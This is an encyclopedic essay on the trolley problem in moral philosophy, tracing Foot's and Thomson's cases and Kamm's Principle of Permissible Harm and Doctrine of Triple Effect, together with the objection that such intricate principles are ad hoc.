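# Intricate moral principles fitted to trolley cases, and the objection that they are ad hoc

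## The trolley cases and the search for a principle that fits them

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when someone may kill one person to save several others. It takes its name from a set of short imaginary cases, many of them about a runaway trolley. Each case weighs one death against five, but people's judgments about what the agent may do change sharply from case to case. The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley in passing in a 1967 essay on abortion. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, named the problem in 1976 and devised several of the standard cases. Philosophers have proposed principles to explain the judgments ever since. Some of these principles, especially Frances Kamm's, are very intricate, and critics complain that Kamm has merely redescribed the judgments she set out to explain.

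### Five cases

In the Driver Case, the brakes of a trolley fail as it comes round a bend towards five workmen. The banks are too steep for them to get off the track. The driver can steer onto a spur of track where there is one workman, who also cannot escape. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, reported that everybody she had asked thought the driver may turn, and that some thought he must.

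The Transplant Case also sets five lives against one. A surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs: two need a lung, two a kidney and one a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for a check-up, but he declines to donate. Everybody Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not take his organs anyway. A verdict is an intuitive judgment, like this one, that an act in a described case is permissible or impermissible.

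In the Bystander Case, the driver has fainted, and a passer-by can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto the spur. Thomson thought that he may do so, and many people agree. In the Footbridge Case, the only way to stop the trolley is to shove a very heavy man off a bridge into its path. Everyone she asked said that one may not do this. The Loop Case changes the Bystander Case by extending the spur so that it curves round and rejoins the main line. The trolley would then come back and hit the five if the one workman's body were not large enough to stop it. Thomson thought that the bystander may still turn the trolley, since a bit more track could hardly make a major moral difference, though she noted that some people feel more uneasy about this case.

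An act consequentialist, who holds that it is always right to bring about the best outcome, finds none of this puzzling. Five survivors are better than one, so (wider effects aside) the surgeon should operate. Nonconsequentialists, as Kamm defines them in *Who Turned the Trolley?* (2013), deny that producing the greater good is always right, though they can grant that consequences matter. Many of them believe in a side constraint on harming people, which takes priority over the greater good, so that we may pursue that good only in ways that respect the constraint. The surgeon in Transplant seems clearly to violate it. But the driver also kills one to save five, and hardly anyone thinks that he violates a constraint. The nonconsequentialist therefore has to explain what exactly the constraint rules out.

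Philosophers usually look for an explanation through reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls named. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments in the light of argument and theory, and treats it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. If a principle implies that the surgeon may operate, one can drop the principle, amend it or, if it is attractive enough, decide that the verdict was wrong. Kamm likens the trolley cases to scientific experiments, saying they look artificial because philosophers design them so that rival theories imply different verdicts. Early in the problem's history, philosophers almost always responded to a counterexample by revising or dropping the principle and keeping the verdict.

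### Intending a death and foreseeing it

The first candidate was the centuries-old Doctrine of Double Effect (DDE). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker provided he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Catholic moralists later turned the idea into a test with four conditions. The act must be good or indifferent in itself. The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be weighty enough to justify allowing the bad. The traditional version absolutely forbids killing an innocent person as a means. Secular versions hold only that harm intended as a means is harder to justify than equal harm that is merely foreseen.

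Foot (1967) tested the doctrine of double effect (DDE) on two cases in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. In the first, rioters hold five hostages, and a judge can prevent bloodshed only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the second, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a track with five men on it to a track with one. Most people are appalled by the judge's option but accept the driver's without hesitation. The DDE fits both verdicts because the driver foresees a death that is not part of his plan, while the judge's plan requires one. If the man on the other track escaped by finding a foothold in the tunnel wall, the driver would not get down and kill him with a crowbar. The surgeon's plan in Transplant is like the judge's, since it very nearly requires a death.

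Foot saw a difficulty with "near enough". She imagined a party of cavers whose fat companion gets stuck in the mouth of the cave while floodwater rises behind him. They could escape by blasting him out with dynamite. They might then plead that they meant only to blow him into small pieces, and that his death was a side effect. Foot thought any sensible defender of the DDE would reject this plea, but would struggle to say how close a harm must be to the intended means before it counts as intended. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and they still have no agreed solution.

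She set it aside because she had a better objection. In her Gas Case, doctors can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient whom they cannot move. His death helps nobody, so it is as much a side effect as the death on the spur, yet making the gas seems plainly wrong. In Kamm's trolley version, the driver can stop the trolley by setting off a bomb, but a flying piece of the bomb will kill someone nearby. Kamm judges that wrong too.

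Foot took the DDE to claim only that it is *sometimes* permissible to cause as a side effect what one may not aim at, so the Gas Case does not refute the doctrine as she stated it. But the case does show that the DDE doesn't explain why the driver may turn the trolley. The doctors don't intend to kill anyone either, yet what they do is impermissible, so the driver's act must be permissible for some other reason. Kamm also describes a driver who turns the trolley away from five people only because his enemy is standing on the other track. His motive is vile, but it still seems permissible for him to turn.

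### Killing and letting die

Foot's own proposal is that negative duties, which are duties to refrain from injuring people, are stricter than positive duties, which are duties to bring them aid. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge, the surgeon and the doctors with the gas would each be injuring someone in order to bring aid to others, so her distinction can also explain the Gas Case. It also explains why a hospital may give a scarce drug to five patients who each need a fifth of the dose rather than to a sixth who needs all of it, since the doctors are choosing only between duties to bring aid.

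Foot argued only that someone who rejects the DDE need not conclude that the size of the evil always decides. She did not argue that one may never injure one person to aid many. One of her own variants is hard to fit to her proposal. Suppose we deliberately let a beggar starve because medical researchers need bodies. We injure nobody in the ordinary sense, but it seems as bad as killing him. Foot suggested that we presumably see this as a breach of a negative duty, but she did not say why failing to feed someone should count as one. This looks like a reclassification made to save the verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), by 1985 she was defending a version of the DDE alongside the distinction between doing and allowing, partly to deal with a case in which doctors withhold a drug from a patient so that they can use his organs.

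Thomson reduced the proposal to two claims, that killing one is worse than letting five die and that killing five is worse than killing one. She then asked what happens if the surgeon in Transplant poisoned his five patients himself, hoping to inherit from them, and now repents. If they die, he will have killed five people. He therefore seems to face the driver's choice between killing five and killing one, but he still may not cut up the young man. One can repair the account by comparing only what the agent would be doing here and now. A surgeon who stands by is not *now* doing anything to the five that kills them. Kamm's reply to Foot also works against the repaired account. In her case, the driver can press a button that topples a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path. His alternatives here and now are killing five and killing one, and toppling the man still seems wrong.

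So Foot's proposal allows too much, and the Bystander Case suggests that it also forbids some permissible acts. A bystander who leaves the switch alone lets five people die but does not kill them, whereas if he throws it he kills one person. Foot's ranking therefore forbids him to throw it. Thomson was convinced that he may, and the search for a principle turned from whether the agent kills to how the agent kills.

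### Thomson's two replacements

In 1976, Thomson's *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* had already taken up the common belief that killing is worse than letting die. Mahon (2021) follows its argument closely in *Murderer At The Switch*. Thomson's bystander is Frank, a passenger who can steer the trolley after the driver dies of shock. Her explanation was that Frank deflects an existing threat from a larger group onto a smaller one, whereas the surgeon brings a different threat to bear. That alone does not rule out Footbridge, where the trolley also hits one person instead of five, so she added that the agent must do something to the threat and not to the person.

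Thomson also required that the one have no more claim against the threat than any of the five. If the Mayor has invited a convalescent to picnic on a disused track, and the five are workmen who draw extra pay for the danger, nobody may turn the trolley onto the picnicker. If the one is a schoolboy who climbed the fence past the warning signs, Thomson thought the trolley must be turned onto him. Some readers may find it obvious that acting on a trolley rather than on a person makes no ethical difference. As the course notes *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases* point out, the argument gives these readers no reason to accept the principle unless they are even surer of the verdicts about the cases.

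By 1985 Thomson was describing her earlier self as "blundering around in the dark", and she started again. She first considered the idea, which she took from Kant, that the surgeon uses his victim merely as a means. One test of whether an agent uses someone in this sense is whether he could still save the five if the one person vanished just before he acted. The bystander could, but the surgeon could not. The agent in the Loop Case could not either, yet Thomson thought that he may turn the trolley. The Gas Case is also a problem for the idea, because the doctors use nobody and still may not proceed.

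Thomson next considered rights. She preferred to grant that the surgeon and the bystander both infringe their victims' rights, and looked for something that could outweigh the infringement only in the bystander's case. She was wary of saying that the surgeon infringes the young man's right to life while the bystander infringes no right at all. If the only ground for denying the workman a right is that the bystander may kill him, then his lacking the right cannot explain why the bystander may kill him. Critics of the intricate principles would later demand much the same kind of independent support for them.

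Her answer was a "distributive exemption". One may make something that already threatens five people threaten one person instead, provided that the means of doing so do not themselves infringe a stringent right of that person. Turning a trolley onto a track wrongs nobody in itself, so the workman would have no complaint if it missed him, but shoving a man off a bridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt. The exemption covers Loop but not the doctors with the gas, because they create a new threat.

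Thomson chose some of the principle's wording to fit particular cases. One could tip the man off the bridge by wobbling the handrail, and wobbling a handrail infringes nobody's rights, so she defined "means" to include whatever the agent must succeed in doing *by* wobbling it. Other people told her that the bystander may proceed even if he has to borrow the workman's nail file to work the switch. She was not sure, but accepted their view and added "stringent" to the principle. She also admitted that it was not clear to her why there should be an exemption for exactly this kind of act. Its merits were that it allowed an agent to make an existing threat endanger fewer people, and that it seemed to sort the cases correctly.

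Thomson's exemption does not fit every case. A Harvard course handout, also titled *The Trolley Problem* (2007), ends its series of principles and counterexamples with one of Kamm's. The five sit on a large turntable, and the only way to get them out of the trolley's path is to push the turntable, which swings into a bystander and kills him. Kamm thinks this is permissible, but Thomson's exemption does not apply because nobody has redirected the trolley. The next attempt in the series is Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm, which makes permissibility depend on the causal relations between the harm, the good and the means of producing the good.

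### Which contrast is the trolley problem?

Thomson used the name "trolley problem" for two different puzzles. In 1976 she asked why the driver may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not operate, and in 1985 she asked the same question about a bystander instead of the driver. Later she narrowed the question to the bystander at the switch and the bystander on the footbridge. In *The Trolley Problem*, an essay collection he edited, Lillehammer records her regret at having "muddied the water", though she thought it had done no real harm.

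Foot's distinction between injuring and aiding handles the driver and the surgeon quite well. It fails only for the bystander, and much of the later intricacy comes from trying to let him turn the trolley while still forbidding the surgeon to operate. Someone who gives up the verdict that the bystander may turn the trolley, as Thomson did in 2008, can go back to something close to Foot's distinction. Kamm objects that this would leave part of the problem unsolved, because we would still need to explain why a driver may turn his trolley but may not topple a man in front of it. She counts all of these contrasts as parts of one problem.

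Foot remarked that the DDE, as Catholics applied it to abortion, had often struck outsiders as "complete sophistry". Critics have made a similar complaint about later principles, calling them ad hoc casuistry. Casuistry is the practice of settling moral questions case by case, but as a term of abuse it means drawing ever finer distinctions to reach the answer one wanted. The critics argue that philosophers added each new clause because a counterexample required it, with no independent reason to think that it marks a moral difference, so the principle's agreement with the verdicts is no evidence that it is true.

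## Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm

Frances Kamm acknowledges that the cycle of proposing principles and finding counterexamples can be long. In the second of her 2013 lectures, she warned her audience that even the many cases she was about to describe would not be enough. She thinks the work is worthwhile because the simple principles people first propose are very probably false, and because nobody knows what a principle commits them to until they have tested it on a range of cases.

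### Consulting one's own verdicts

Kamm told Voorhoeve (2009), in the interview *Frances Kamm*, that she has no considered judgment about a case until she has something like a visual experience of it. She imagines the situation in detail, down to which way the side track runs, and tries to have no preconceptions. She reaches a verdict before asking which feature of the case produced it.

Her example was the Loop Case, in which the trolley, once turned, would loop back and hit the five if the one man's body did not stop it. A person who starts from the principle "Don't treat someone as a mere means" will immediately condemn turning the trolley. Kamm takes Thomson to be telling us to forget the principle and look at the case. People who do so are often surprised to find that they accept turning the trolley and still believe in the principle. Kamm does not conclude that the principle is false,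 because turning the trolley may not violate it. In that case, these people had misunderstood what the principle forbids.

Kamm's second example is about organ transplants. A doctor and a janitor each need an organ, and the doctor would go on to save five other lives. Kamm thought that the doctor should not get priority, which seems to support the principle about mere means. But suppose Kamm has several organs to distribute. A and B are on her side of a river, and five more patients are on the far side. She is too weak to cross, but if B gets the first organ, B will be strong enough to take the others over. In this case Kamm thought it permissible to prefer B because B is useful. She tentatively explained that B is useful for distributing the resource she has, while the doctor is useful only to people who need something else. Voorhoeve objected that giving B the organ doesn't treat B merely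 as a means, since it also saves B's life. Kamm told him to consider A, who is refused an organ for not being useful.

Kamm's fullest treatment of harming is her book *Intricate Ethics* (2007). In a passage quoted in Woollard's *Intricate Ethics and Inviolability* (2008), she says one person's verdicts are worth studying because people who respond to cases embody principles, "which may be thought of as an internal program". The philosopher's task, in her view, is to make this program explicit. She thinks one person achieves more by analysing her own judgments than researchers would by running surveys. If a plausible principle conflicts with a verdict, she gives up the principle.

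Kamm doesn't think that fitting our verdicts about cases proves a principle true. She told Voorhoeve that everyone might make the same moral mistake, just as nearly everyone makes certain mistakes about probability. She thinks a principle must also express some morally significant idea. If a principle that fits seems trivial, her first reaction is that she must be missing something and should think harder. She admits she might eventually reject the verdicts, but says she is much less willing to do so than some defenders of reflective equilibrium.

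### From the Gas Case to the turntable

Most writers on the problem ask why one may turn the trolley but not push the man. Kamm began instead by contrasting turning the trolley with Foot's Gas Case, where fumes from the cure kill another patient. Both deaths are unintended side effects, so a rule against using people can't explain the difference between the cases.

Kamm (2016), in *The Trolley Problem and Aggression*, recalls that her first step was to alter Foot's example. In her Breathe Normally Case, the gas is harmless and cures the five. Once well, they breathe normally, which stirs up germs that had been safely shut away, and the germs kill one other person. Kamm judged that the doctors may use the gas. As in Foot's case, five people are saved and one dies, and the doctors foresee the death without intending it. But in Foot's case the death results from the gas, which is only a means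 of saving the five, whereas in Kamm's it results from the five being alive and well, which is the good the doctors were trying to achieve.

The turntable case, which Kamm calls the Lazy Susan Case, has the same structure. In a second version, the table hits nobody, but the arrival of the five in the safe area sets off a rockslide that kills someone. She thinks that one may turn the table there too. If she is right, turning the table can be permissible even if the agent doesn't redistribute a threat the five already faced, because the rocks never threatened them. It can also be permissible even if the agent pushes someone, because in the first version the table pushes a bystander to his death.

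The Two-Trolleys Case looks much more like the Bystander Case, but Kamm's verdict on it is the opposite. A trolley is heading for the five, and the bystander can't divert it directly. He can, however, turn a second trolley, which is running harmlessly on another track, so that it knocks the first one off course. The second trolley will kill one person on its way. Here too the agent only turns a trolley, and the death is a side effect that helps nobody. Kamm thinks he may not turn it, and she gives the same verdict on the driver who stops his trolley with a bomb.

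### The noncausal flip side

In Two-Trolleys, the second trolley has to hit the first before the five are out of danger, so its movement causes their safety. In the Bystander Case, nothing else has to happen once the trolley moves away. If the five face no other threat, their safety is the trolley's moving away from them. Kamm calls their safety the noncausal flip side of the trolley's movement, and says that the movement constitutes the good. This puts the Bystander Case very close to Lazy Susan, where the five's being safe kills the one.

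The five's safety is the flip side of the trolley's movement, not of the bystander's flipping the switch. Flipping the switch causes the trolley to turn, so it is only a cause of the five's safety. Kamm says this is not a problem for the account, because the trolley is what hits the man.

Kamm worked out a complication about time in response to comments from Derek Parfit. The trolley's moving away constitutes only the first instant in which the five are out of danger. Nobody should kill a man to give five people one more instant of life, so the good that justifies his death has to be the years they can expect to live. Kamm answers that the first instant is a part of those years as well as one of their causes, which is why her principle mentions "components" of the greater good.

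The principle's prohibition also explains a verdict that Thomson's rule about redirecting threats does not obviously cover. Suppose that the trolley is heading for a tool that someone needs to save many lives. According to Brand-Ballard's review of *Intricate Ethics*, Kamm thinks one may not turn this trolley onto a person. Saving the tool is only a means to saving those lives, since someone still has to use it.

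The distinction between causing a good and constituting it is clear when the good is five people's escape from a trolley, but it is harder to draw in other cases. The philosopher Guido Pincione suggested that a government might tax the rich on the same grounds that a bystander turns the trolley, if the subsidies that help the poor are the flip side of the measure that also triggers the taxes. Kamm replies that the greater good comes only when people have the money in hand, not when the subsidy becomes law, so the measure merely causes the good, as the bomb does. But someone who thought that being granted a subsidy was already a rescue from poverty could apply the same principle and reach the opposite conclusion.

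### The rule and its limits

Kamm combines these verdicts in the Principle of Permissible Harm (PPH). It concerns serious harm to innocent people who threaten nobody, and the version in her lectures has three clauses:

- An act is permissible if the greater good, or a component of it, leads to the lesser harm, or if a means that has either of these as its noncausal flip side does so. This holds even if the harm is direct.
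- An act is impermissible if a mere means of producing the greater good causes the lesser harm, at least if it does so directly.
- An act is impermissible if a mere means causes a lesser harm that is itself a mere means of producing the greater good.

The clauses sort the cases as follows.

| Case | What kills the one | Its relation to the five's survival | Implied verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | The removal of his organs | Harming him is itself the means | Impermissible |
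| Gas | The fumes | Side effect of a mere causal means | Impermissible |
| Two-Trolleys | The second trolley | Side effect of a mere causal means | Impermissible |
| Lazy Susan | Rocks dislodged by the five's arrival | Effect of the good itself | Permissible |
| Bystander | The trolley turned away from the five | Effect of a means whose flip side is the good | Permissible |

Kamm calls the PPH "downstreamish". If we picture causes flowing into effects, a permissible harm is usually downstream of the good, whereas the harm in Transplant is upstream of it.

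Kamm uses "directly" in a special sense. If an agent introduces a whole chain of levers that ends in someone's death, the harm is direct, however long the chain is. The harm is indirect if what the agent introduces disturbs something that was already in the environment, and that thing does the killing. Suppose the doctors' gas is harmless but shifts the air currents, which carry germs to a patient next door. Kamm thinks the doctors may use the gas, though it is a mere means. She adds that it may be permissible to send in the second trolley if it kills only by shaking loose some rocks.

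The distinction gives different verdicts on very similar cases. One may drive five dying people to hospital along a road where the vibrations will topple rocks from the roadside onto a bystander, but not along a road made of loosely packed rocks that will come away under the wheels and kill him. Woollard suspects that many readers will have no strong intuitions about such cases. That is a serious problem for the clause about directness, since a reader with no view about the two roads has little reason to accept it. The contrast between the Gas Case and the Bystander Case does not depend on such fine differences.

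The PPH also has limits. Kamm holds that some people have a special immunity. For example, a country may not deflect an incoming missile onto a neutral state, even if this would kill only twenty neutrals and save a hundred of its own civilians. An act that the PPH forbids can also become permissible as a substitute for one that it allows. Suppose a bystander is about to turn the trolley onto a man to save five others, but then becomes able to topple him in front of it instead, which would stop the trolley and only paralyse his legs. Toppling him would be wrong if it were the only way to save the five. Here it is permissible, because the bystander would otherwise permissibly kill him, and being toppled is far better for him. Kamm calls this the Principle of Secondary Permissibility.

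### The Loop Case and the Tractor Case

The Loop Case looks like a counterexample to the PPH because, as in Footbridge, the five survive only if the trolley hits the one man. Kamm nevertheless thinks the PPH might allow the bystander to turn the trolley, and she argues for this in stages.

In the Loop case, turning the trolley away removes the threat to the five from the front but creates a new one, that the trolley will come back from the other side. Kamm asks us to set aside any threats that the redirection itself creates. The five are then free of every threat they faced independently of what the bystander did. She calls this state the "structural equivalent" of the greater good, meaning a state that would be the greater good if the new threat did not undermine it. This state is the flip side of the trolley's moving away, and the same movement causes the trolley to hit the man. His being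 hit keeps the trolley from coming back, so it sustains a good that the bystander has already brought about. In Footbridge, the agent topples the man to produce such a good, which does not yet exist when he falls.

On this reasoning, the bystander may turn the trolley because it will hit the man, but he may not give it an extra push to make sure that it does. The push would not be needed to get the trolley away from the five, so it would be merely a means of hitting him.

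In the Tractor Case, the trolley and a deadly tractor are both heading for the five. If the bystander turns the trolley, it will hit one man, and his being hit will stop the tractor. As in Loop, turning the trolley saves the five only because it hits somebody. But the tractor was coming whatever the bystander did, so it can't be set aside as a by-product of turning the trolley. Once the trolley has moved away, the five are still about to die, so no component of the greater good exists yet, and the man's being hit would have to *produce* their safety. The PPH therefore counts against turning the trolley, although in her lecture Kamm speaks only of a "possible difference" between this case and Loop.

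A sceptic will notice that much depends on the starting point. The loop of track, like the tractor, was there all along, and only the danger of being hit from behind is new. Kamm has a principled reason for setting that danger aside, because the bystander would be preventing a harm that his own rescue had created. It is much less clear whether this matters enough to make killing a man permissible in one case and wrong in the other.

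### Kamm's own counterexamples

Alastair Norcross and others have attacked the principle with their own cases, but Kamm herself raised two difficulties in the 2013 lectures. The first is Tractor Case II, in which the trolley and the tractor are again heading for the five, and turning the trolley will again kill one man. This time the trolley presses a switch as it turns away, and the switch stops the tractor, rather than the man's being hit.

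It seems permissible to turn this trolley. Yet its moving away doesn't constitute the greater good or any part of it, because the five are still about to die until the switch is pressed. The trolley's movement is therefore only a cause of their survival, and it kills a man directly. Such cases are not unusual, since people often face several dangers at once, and an agent who removes one may have to rely on something harmless to deal with the rest. Kamm concluded that she had linked being free of a threat too closely to the greater good. The trolley's moving away does constitute the five's being free of the threat from the trolley, but being free of one threat need not be any part of the greater good.

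Kamm's repair uses the weaker relation. The second trolley in Two-Trolleys is a mere means of removing a threat. In Tractor Case II, the removal itself kills the man, and Kamm now allows this if his death is a side effect or helps to sustain what the agent has already achieved. If his death is needed to produce the good, she keeps the stricter condition that its cause must have a component of the greater good as its flip side. This still excludes the original Tractor Case. The first half of the repair has some plausibility apart from the case that prompted it, since it would be odd if saving people from a trolley became wrong because they faced a second danger that could be dealt with harmlessly. The stricter condition has less support apart from the verdicts it gives.

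In the second counterexample, a trolley is heading for eight people. A bystander can turn it left, where it will kill one person, or right, where it will disconnect a life-support machine that he owns and that is keeping five other people alive. He has no duty to provide the machine. Kamm thinks he should turn the trolley right and let the five die. But more people would survive if he turned it left, and the one would die as a result of the trolley's moving away from the eight. The PPH seems to allow turning it left, so it permits too much.

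Kamm proposes that a good can justify a harm only if someone would have a complaint if the good did not come about. The five on the machine have no complaint if their benefactor withdraws his help, but the one person has a complaint if a trolley hits him. In the Bystander Case, the five on the track would also have a complaint. Kamm has to use the word loosely, because she wants the verdict on that case to stay the same even if the wind, rather than a driver, set the trolley moving, and then nobody would have wronged the five. She says they may have a complaint simply because no rightful treatment of them is taking place. In this sense, "complaint" comes close to meaning that nothing justifies letting them die in this way, which is partly what the principle was supposed to help settle.

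### What the people in danger may do

The PPH is about how a death comes about, so one would expect it to limit everyone in much the same way, and Kamm argues that it does. Suppose that a driver can let his trolley kill five people, turn it onto a track where it will knock two others off a bridge, or press a switch that drops one man in front of it. If only the number of people he kills mattered, he should drop the man. Kamm thinks that he is permitted to kill the two but perhaps not the one, because the two would die from the removal of the threat, while the one would be used as a means of removing it.

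She then asks what the five may do for themselves. They may not topple anyone or set off a bomb, even to save their own lives. But they may step off the track, even if the trolley is programmed to head towards someone else when they do. They may hold up a shield that will deflect it onto him, and they may go on breathing if their breath would push it away. It would be strange if people who may do all this had to stand still and die when they could push the trolley away. An opponent might say that pushing it is a deliberate act, like setting off the bomb. Kamm replies that this overlooks the difference between acting on the thing that threatens them and acting on something else. This may be her best argument for the verdict on the Bystander Case, because it does not start by assuming that anyone may turn a trolley.

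Suppose that a trolley is heading for one person, and every way of escaping will kill five others. Kamm thinks that he may still jump to safe ground, even if his landing starts a rockslide that kills them, but that he may not bomb the trolley or topple five people in front of it. Something other than the greater good must justify his jump. She concluded that the PPH has two separable parts, one that distinguishes ways of causing harm and one that applies those distinctions when an agent kills fewer people to save more. The first part still restricts someone who is saving only himself. If his friends may do for him what he may do for himself, a bystander who loves him might even be permitted to turn the trolley from him onto five people, a conclusion Kamm calls "rather shocking". An impartial bystander may not turn it.

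Kamm has changed one of her verdicts. Brand-Ballard reports that in 2007 she held that a man may not turn a trolley away from himself towards five people if it was heading for him from the start. In the 2013 lectures she left the question open, and by 2016 she thought he could push it away. So she does revise verdicts when they fit poorly with enough of her others. A principle she fitted to her verdicts in 2007 was therefore fitted partly to one she later gave up.

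### Later versions

Kamm had set out the core of the PPH before the 2013 lectures, in the second volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1996). In *Intricate Ethics* she proposed a successor, the Doctrine of Productive Purity, which Brand-Ballard quotes in full. Its first clause says that if nothing yet justifies a harm, a greater good cannot justify it when the harm is needed to produce that good. The good can justify the harm when components of the good cause it, even if the harm then helps to sustain the good. The second clause requires that it be *possible* for the harm to result from the good "working itself out", or from a means that has the good as its flip side, with a possible exception for indirect side effects. The word "possible" matters because Kamm does not think the actual course of events settles whether an act is permissible. If an act opens a way to the good that needs no harm,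 it may be permissible even if a harm turns out to produce the good.

*The Trolley Problem Mysteries* (2015) contains Kamm's lectures and comments by Thomson, Thomas Hurka and Shelly Kagan. A review of the book in Metapsychology, also titled *The Trolley Problem Mysteries*, quotes a statement of the PPH that closely matches the one Kamm gave in the lectures. Her reply to the commentators, *The Trolley Problem Mysteries on Trial* (2016), describes several variations, including Productive Purity, which she now calls a principle.

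In the same period Kamm came to doubt the contrast she had started with. She noticed that in the Breathe Normally Case, the good kills only by way of germs already in the room. She therefore devised the Cramped Quarters Case, in which the good kills directly. Six people are packed so tightly that if five of them recover, their expanding chests will stop the sixth from breathing. If it is wrong to cure the five, then the doctors in Breathe Normally are permitted to act only because the harm passes through the germs. In that case, it may not matter whether a good or a mere means disturbed the germs. Kamm suggested that the PPH might have to give way to an "Independent Intermediary Principle", but she did not commit herself to a verdict on Cramped Quarters.

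Kamm argues that turning the trolley would remain permissible because the trolley was there independently. But so was the second trolley in Two-Trolleys, and she thinks it wrong to use that one. She counts an agent's use of something already in the environment as a direct way of causing harm. She still has to appeal to the flip side to distinguish the two trolleys. The first trolley's moving away is the five's safety, while the second trolley's movement only causes it.

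In *Rights and Their Limits*, Kamm (2022) again proposes an account of when it is permissible to harm someone in the trolley problem. Her account allows the person to resist the harm, as she had argued before. She thinks the man on the side track may send the trolley back towards the five, or towards the bystander who turned it, even though the bystander did nothing wrong.

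## The Doctrine of Triple Effect and the Loop Case

The PPH sorts cases by what causes the death and what the death brings about, not by the agent's intentions. Kamm has also approached the Loop Case through intentions, by revising the DDE. She set out this revision, which she calls the Doctrine of Triple Effect (DTE), in a 2000 paper and developed it in *Intricate Ethics*. Otsuka notes in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem* (2008) that she owes the name to Thomas Hurka.

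### How Loop threatens the DDE

The DDE seems to separate the Bystander Case from Footbridge, because the agent needs the trolley to hit the one man in Footbridge but not in the Bystander Case. In Loop, the bystander turns the trolley just as he does in the Bystander Case, but he needs the man's body to stop it, as the agent does in Footbridge. Thomson thought that someone who turned the trolley in Loop would intend to hit the man. The DDE would then count as strongly against turning the trolley as it does against pushing the man in Footbridge, yet turning it seemed permissible to her.

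Opponents of the DDE treat this as a decisive counterexample, as Kaufman reports in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Trolley Problem* (2016). Retreating to the weaker, secular form of the doctrine, which makes intended harm harder to justify but doesn't forbid it, doesn't obviously help. If saving five lives is enough to justify the intended death in Loop, it should also be enough in Footbridge, where one death would likewise save five people.

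In Thomson's original version, the trolley would run right round the loop if nothing stopped it, so the five protect the one just as he protects them. Michael Costa argued that this partly explains why one may turn the trolley. To remove this complication, Otsuka stipulates that if the five were absent, the trolley would continue harmlessly down the main line. The five then do nothing to protect the one. Turning the trolley still seems permissible to most philosophers who have given a view, though the public is much more divided.

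### "Because" and "in order that"

According to the DDE, an agent who knows he will cause a harm may either intend it or merely foresee it. Kamm adds a third possibility, that the agent acts *because* an effect will occur but not *in order that* it occur.

Kamm illustrates the doctrine with the Party Case. A host wants to give a party so that she and her friends can have fun. It will leave a big mess, and she wouldn't give it if she had to clean up alone, but she expects her friends to feel indebted and help. She therefore gives the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel indebted.

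In *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, Liao (2008) traces how Kamm gets from this case to Loop. The fun is the host's primary reason for giving the party. The mess is a "defeater", which would cancel that reason if nothing were done about it. The friends' feeling of debt defeats the defeater, so it gives the host a secondary reason. Kamm claims that one can rely on something to remove an obstacle to one's goal without making that thing a goal.

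In Loop, the bystander's initial problem is the threat to the five from the front, and the new threat from behind corresponds to the mess. This second threat would make turning the trolley pointless if the trolley weren't going to hit the one man and stop. On Kamm's analysis, the bystander turns the trolley because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him. The DTE still forbids him to intend the harm, but it lets him make his action conditional on a harm he doesn't intend. In Footbridge, pushing the man doesn't by itself solve any earlier problem, and its only point is to get the trolley to hit him.

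### Three tests for intention

The Counterfactual Test, a common test for intention, conflicts with Kamm's view. It holds that a person who would act only if a certain effect were going to follow must intend that effect. The bystander in Loop would leave the trolley alone if it were going to miss the man, so the test implies that he intends to hit the man. But it also implies that the host intends to make her friends feel indebted, and Kamm thinks this shows that the test is mistaken.

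Kamm replaces it with three tests adapted from Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action. A person who intends to bring something about looks for ways of doing it. If one way fails, she tries another. And if she is rational, she won't form other intentions that conflict with that one. Kamm argues that the bystander in Loop need not pass any of these tests.

The agent only notices that turning the trolley away from the front of the five will also, with no further effort, cause it to hit the man; he doesn't look for ways to hit him.

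The bystander also doesn't have to be willing to try again. In the Extra Push Case, the trolley would jump over the man and loop back towards the five unless the bystander gave it an additional push. Kamm's causal account already rules out this push, and she thinks that giving it would clearly involve intending to hit the man. But someone willing to turn the trolley in Loop can refuse to give the extra push. In *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics*, Kamm (2008) offers a version without the jump, in which the trolley would drag the man along towards the five unless the extra push brought them both to an abrupt stop.

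Finally, the bystander can consistently turn the trolley and then try to pull the man out of the way. If he fails, the five live. If he succeeds, they die, but they are no worse off than if he had done nothing, and they had some chance of survival. Kamm adds that if the bystander could save the man and didn't, he would be intending the trolley to hit the man. So the DTE permits the act of a rather unusual bystander, who turns the trolley to save five people and is then ready to undo their rescue to save the one. Many people who think they may turn the trolley in Loop have presumably never imagined then trying to save the man.

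### Liao's objections

Liao argues that the first two tests would wrongly imply that some obvious killers do not intend to kill. In his Mortal Enemy Case, your mortal enemy, a guest at a party, asks you to pass a tray of nuts. You realise that he has a deadly allergy to the nuts, though he does not know it. You had not planned to kill him or looked for a way to do it. Etiquette already requires you to pass the tray, and you need do nothing more to kill him. Liao thinks that if you now pass it, you clearly intend to kill him. In Mortal Enemy II, you would make no other attempt on his life if he decided not to eat the nuts, but you still intend to kill him when you pass them.

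These cases don't undermine the third test. Someone who passed the nuts to kill his enemy would be unlikely to then run for the antidote. Otsuka disagrees with Kamm about Loop, but he told her in correspondence that the test about rescuing the man can still be used against the claim that the bystander intends to hit him.

Liao has a more damaging objection to the way Kamm divides up the threats. In the Party Case, having fun and not being left with a mess are two different things, and it is easy to believe that the host is after the fun. In Loop, the bystander's aim is supposedly to keep the trolley from hitting the five *from the front*. Liao finds it implausible that anyone would have this aim, since a trolley from behind is just as lethal and might even arrive sooner. On any sensible description, the bystander wants to stop the trolley from hitting the five at all, and hitting the man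 is how he does it.

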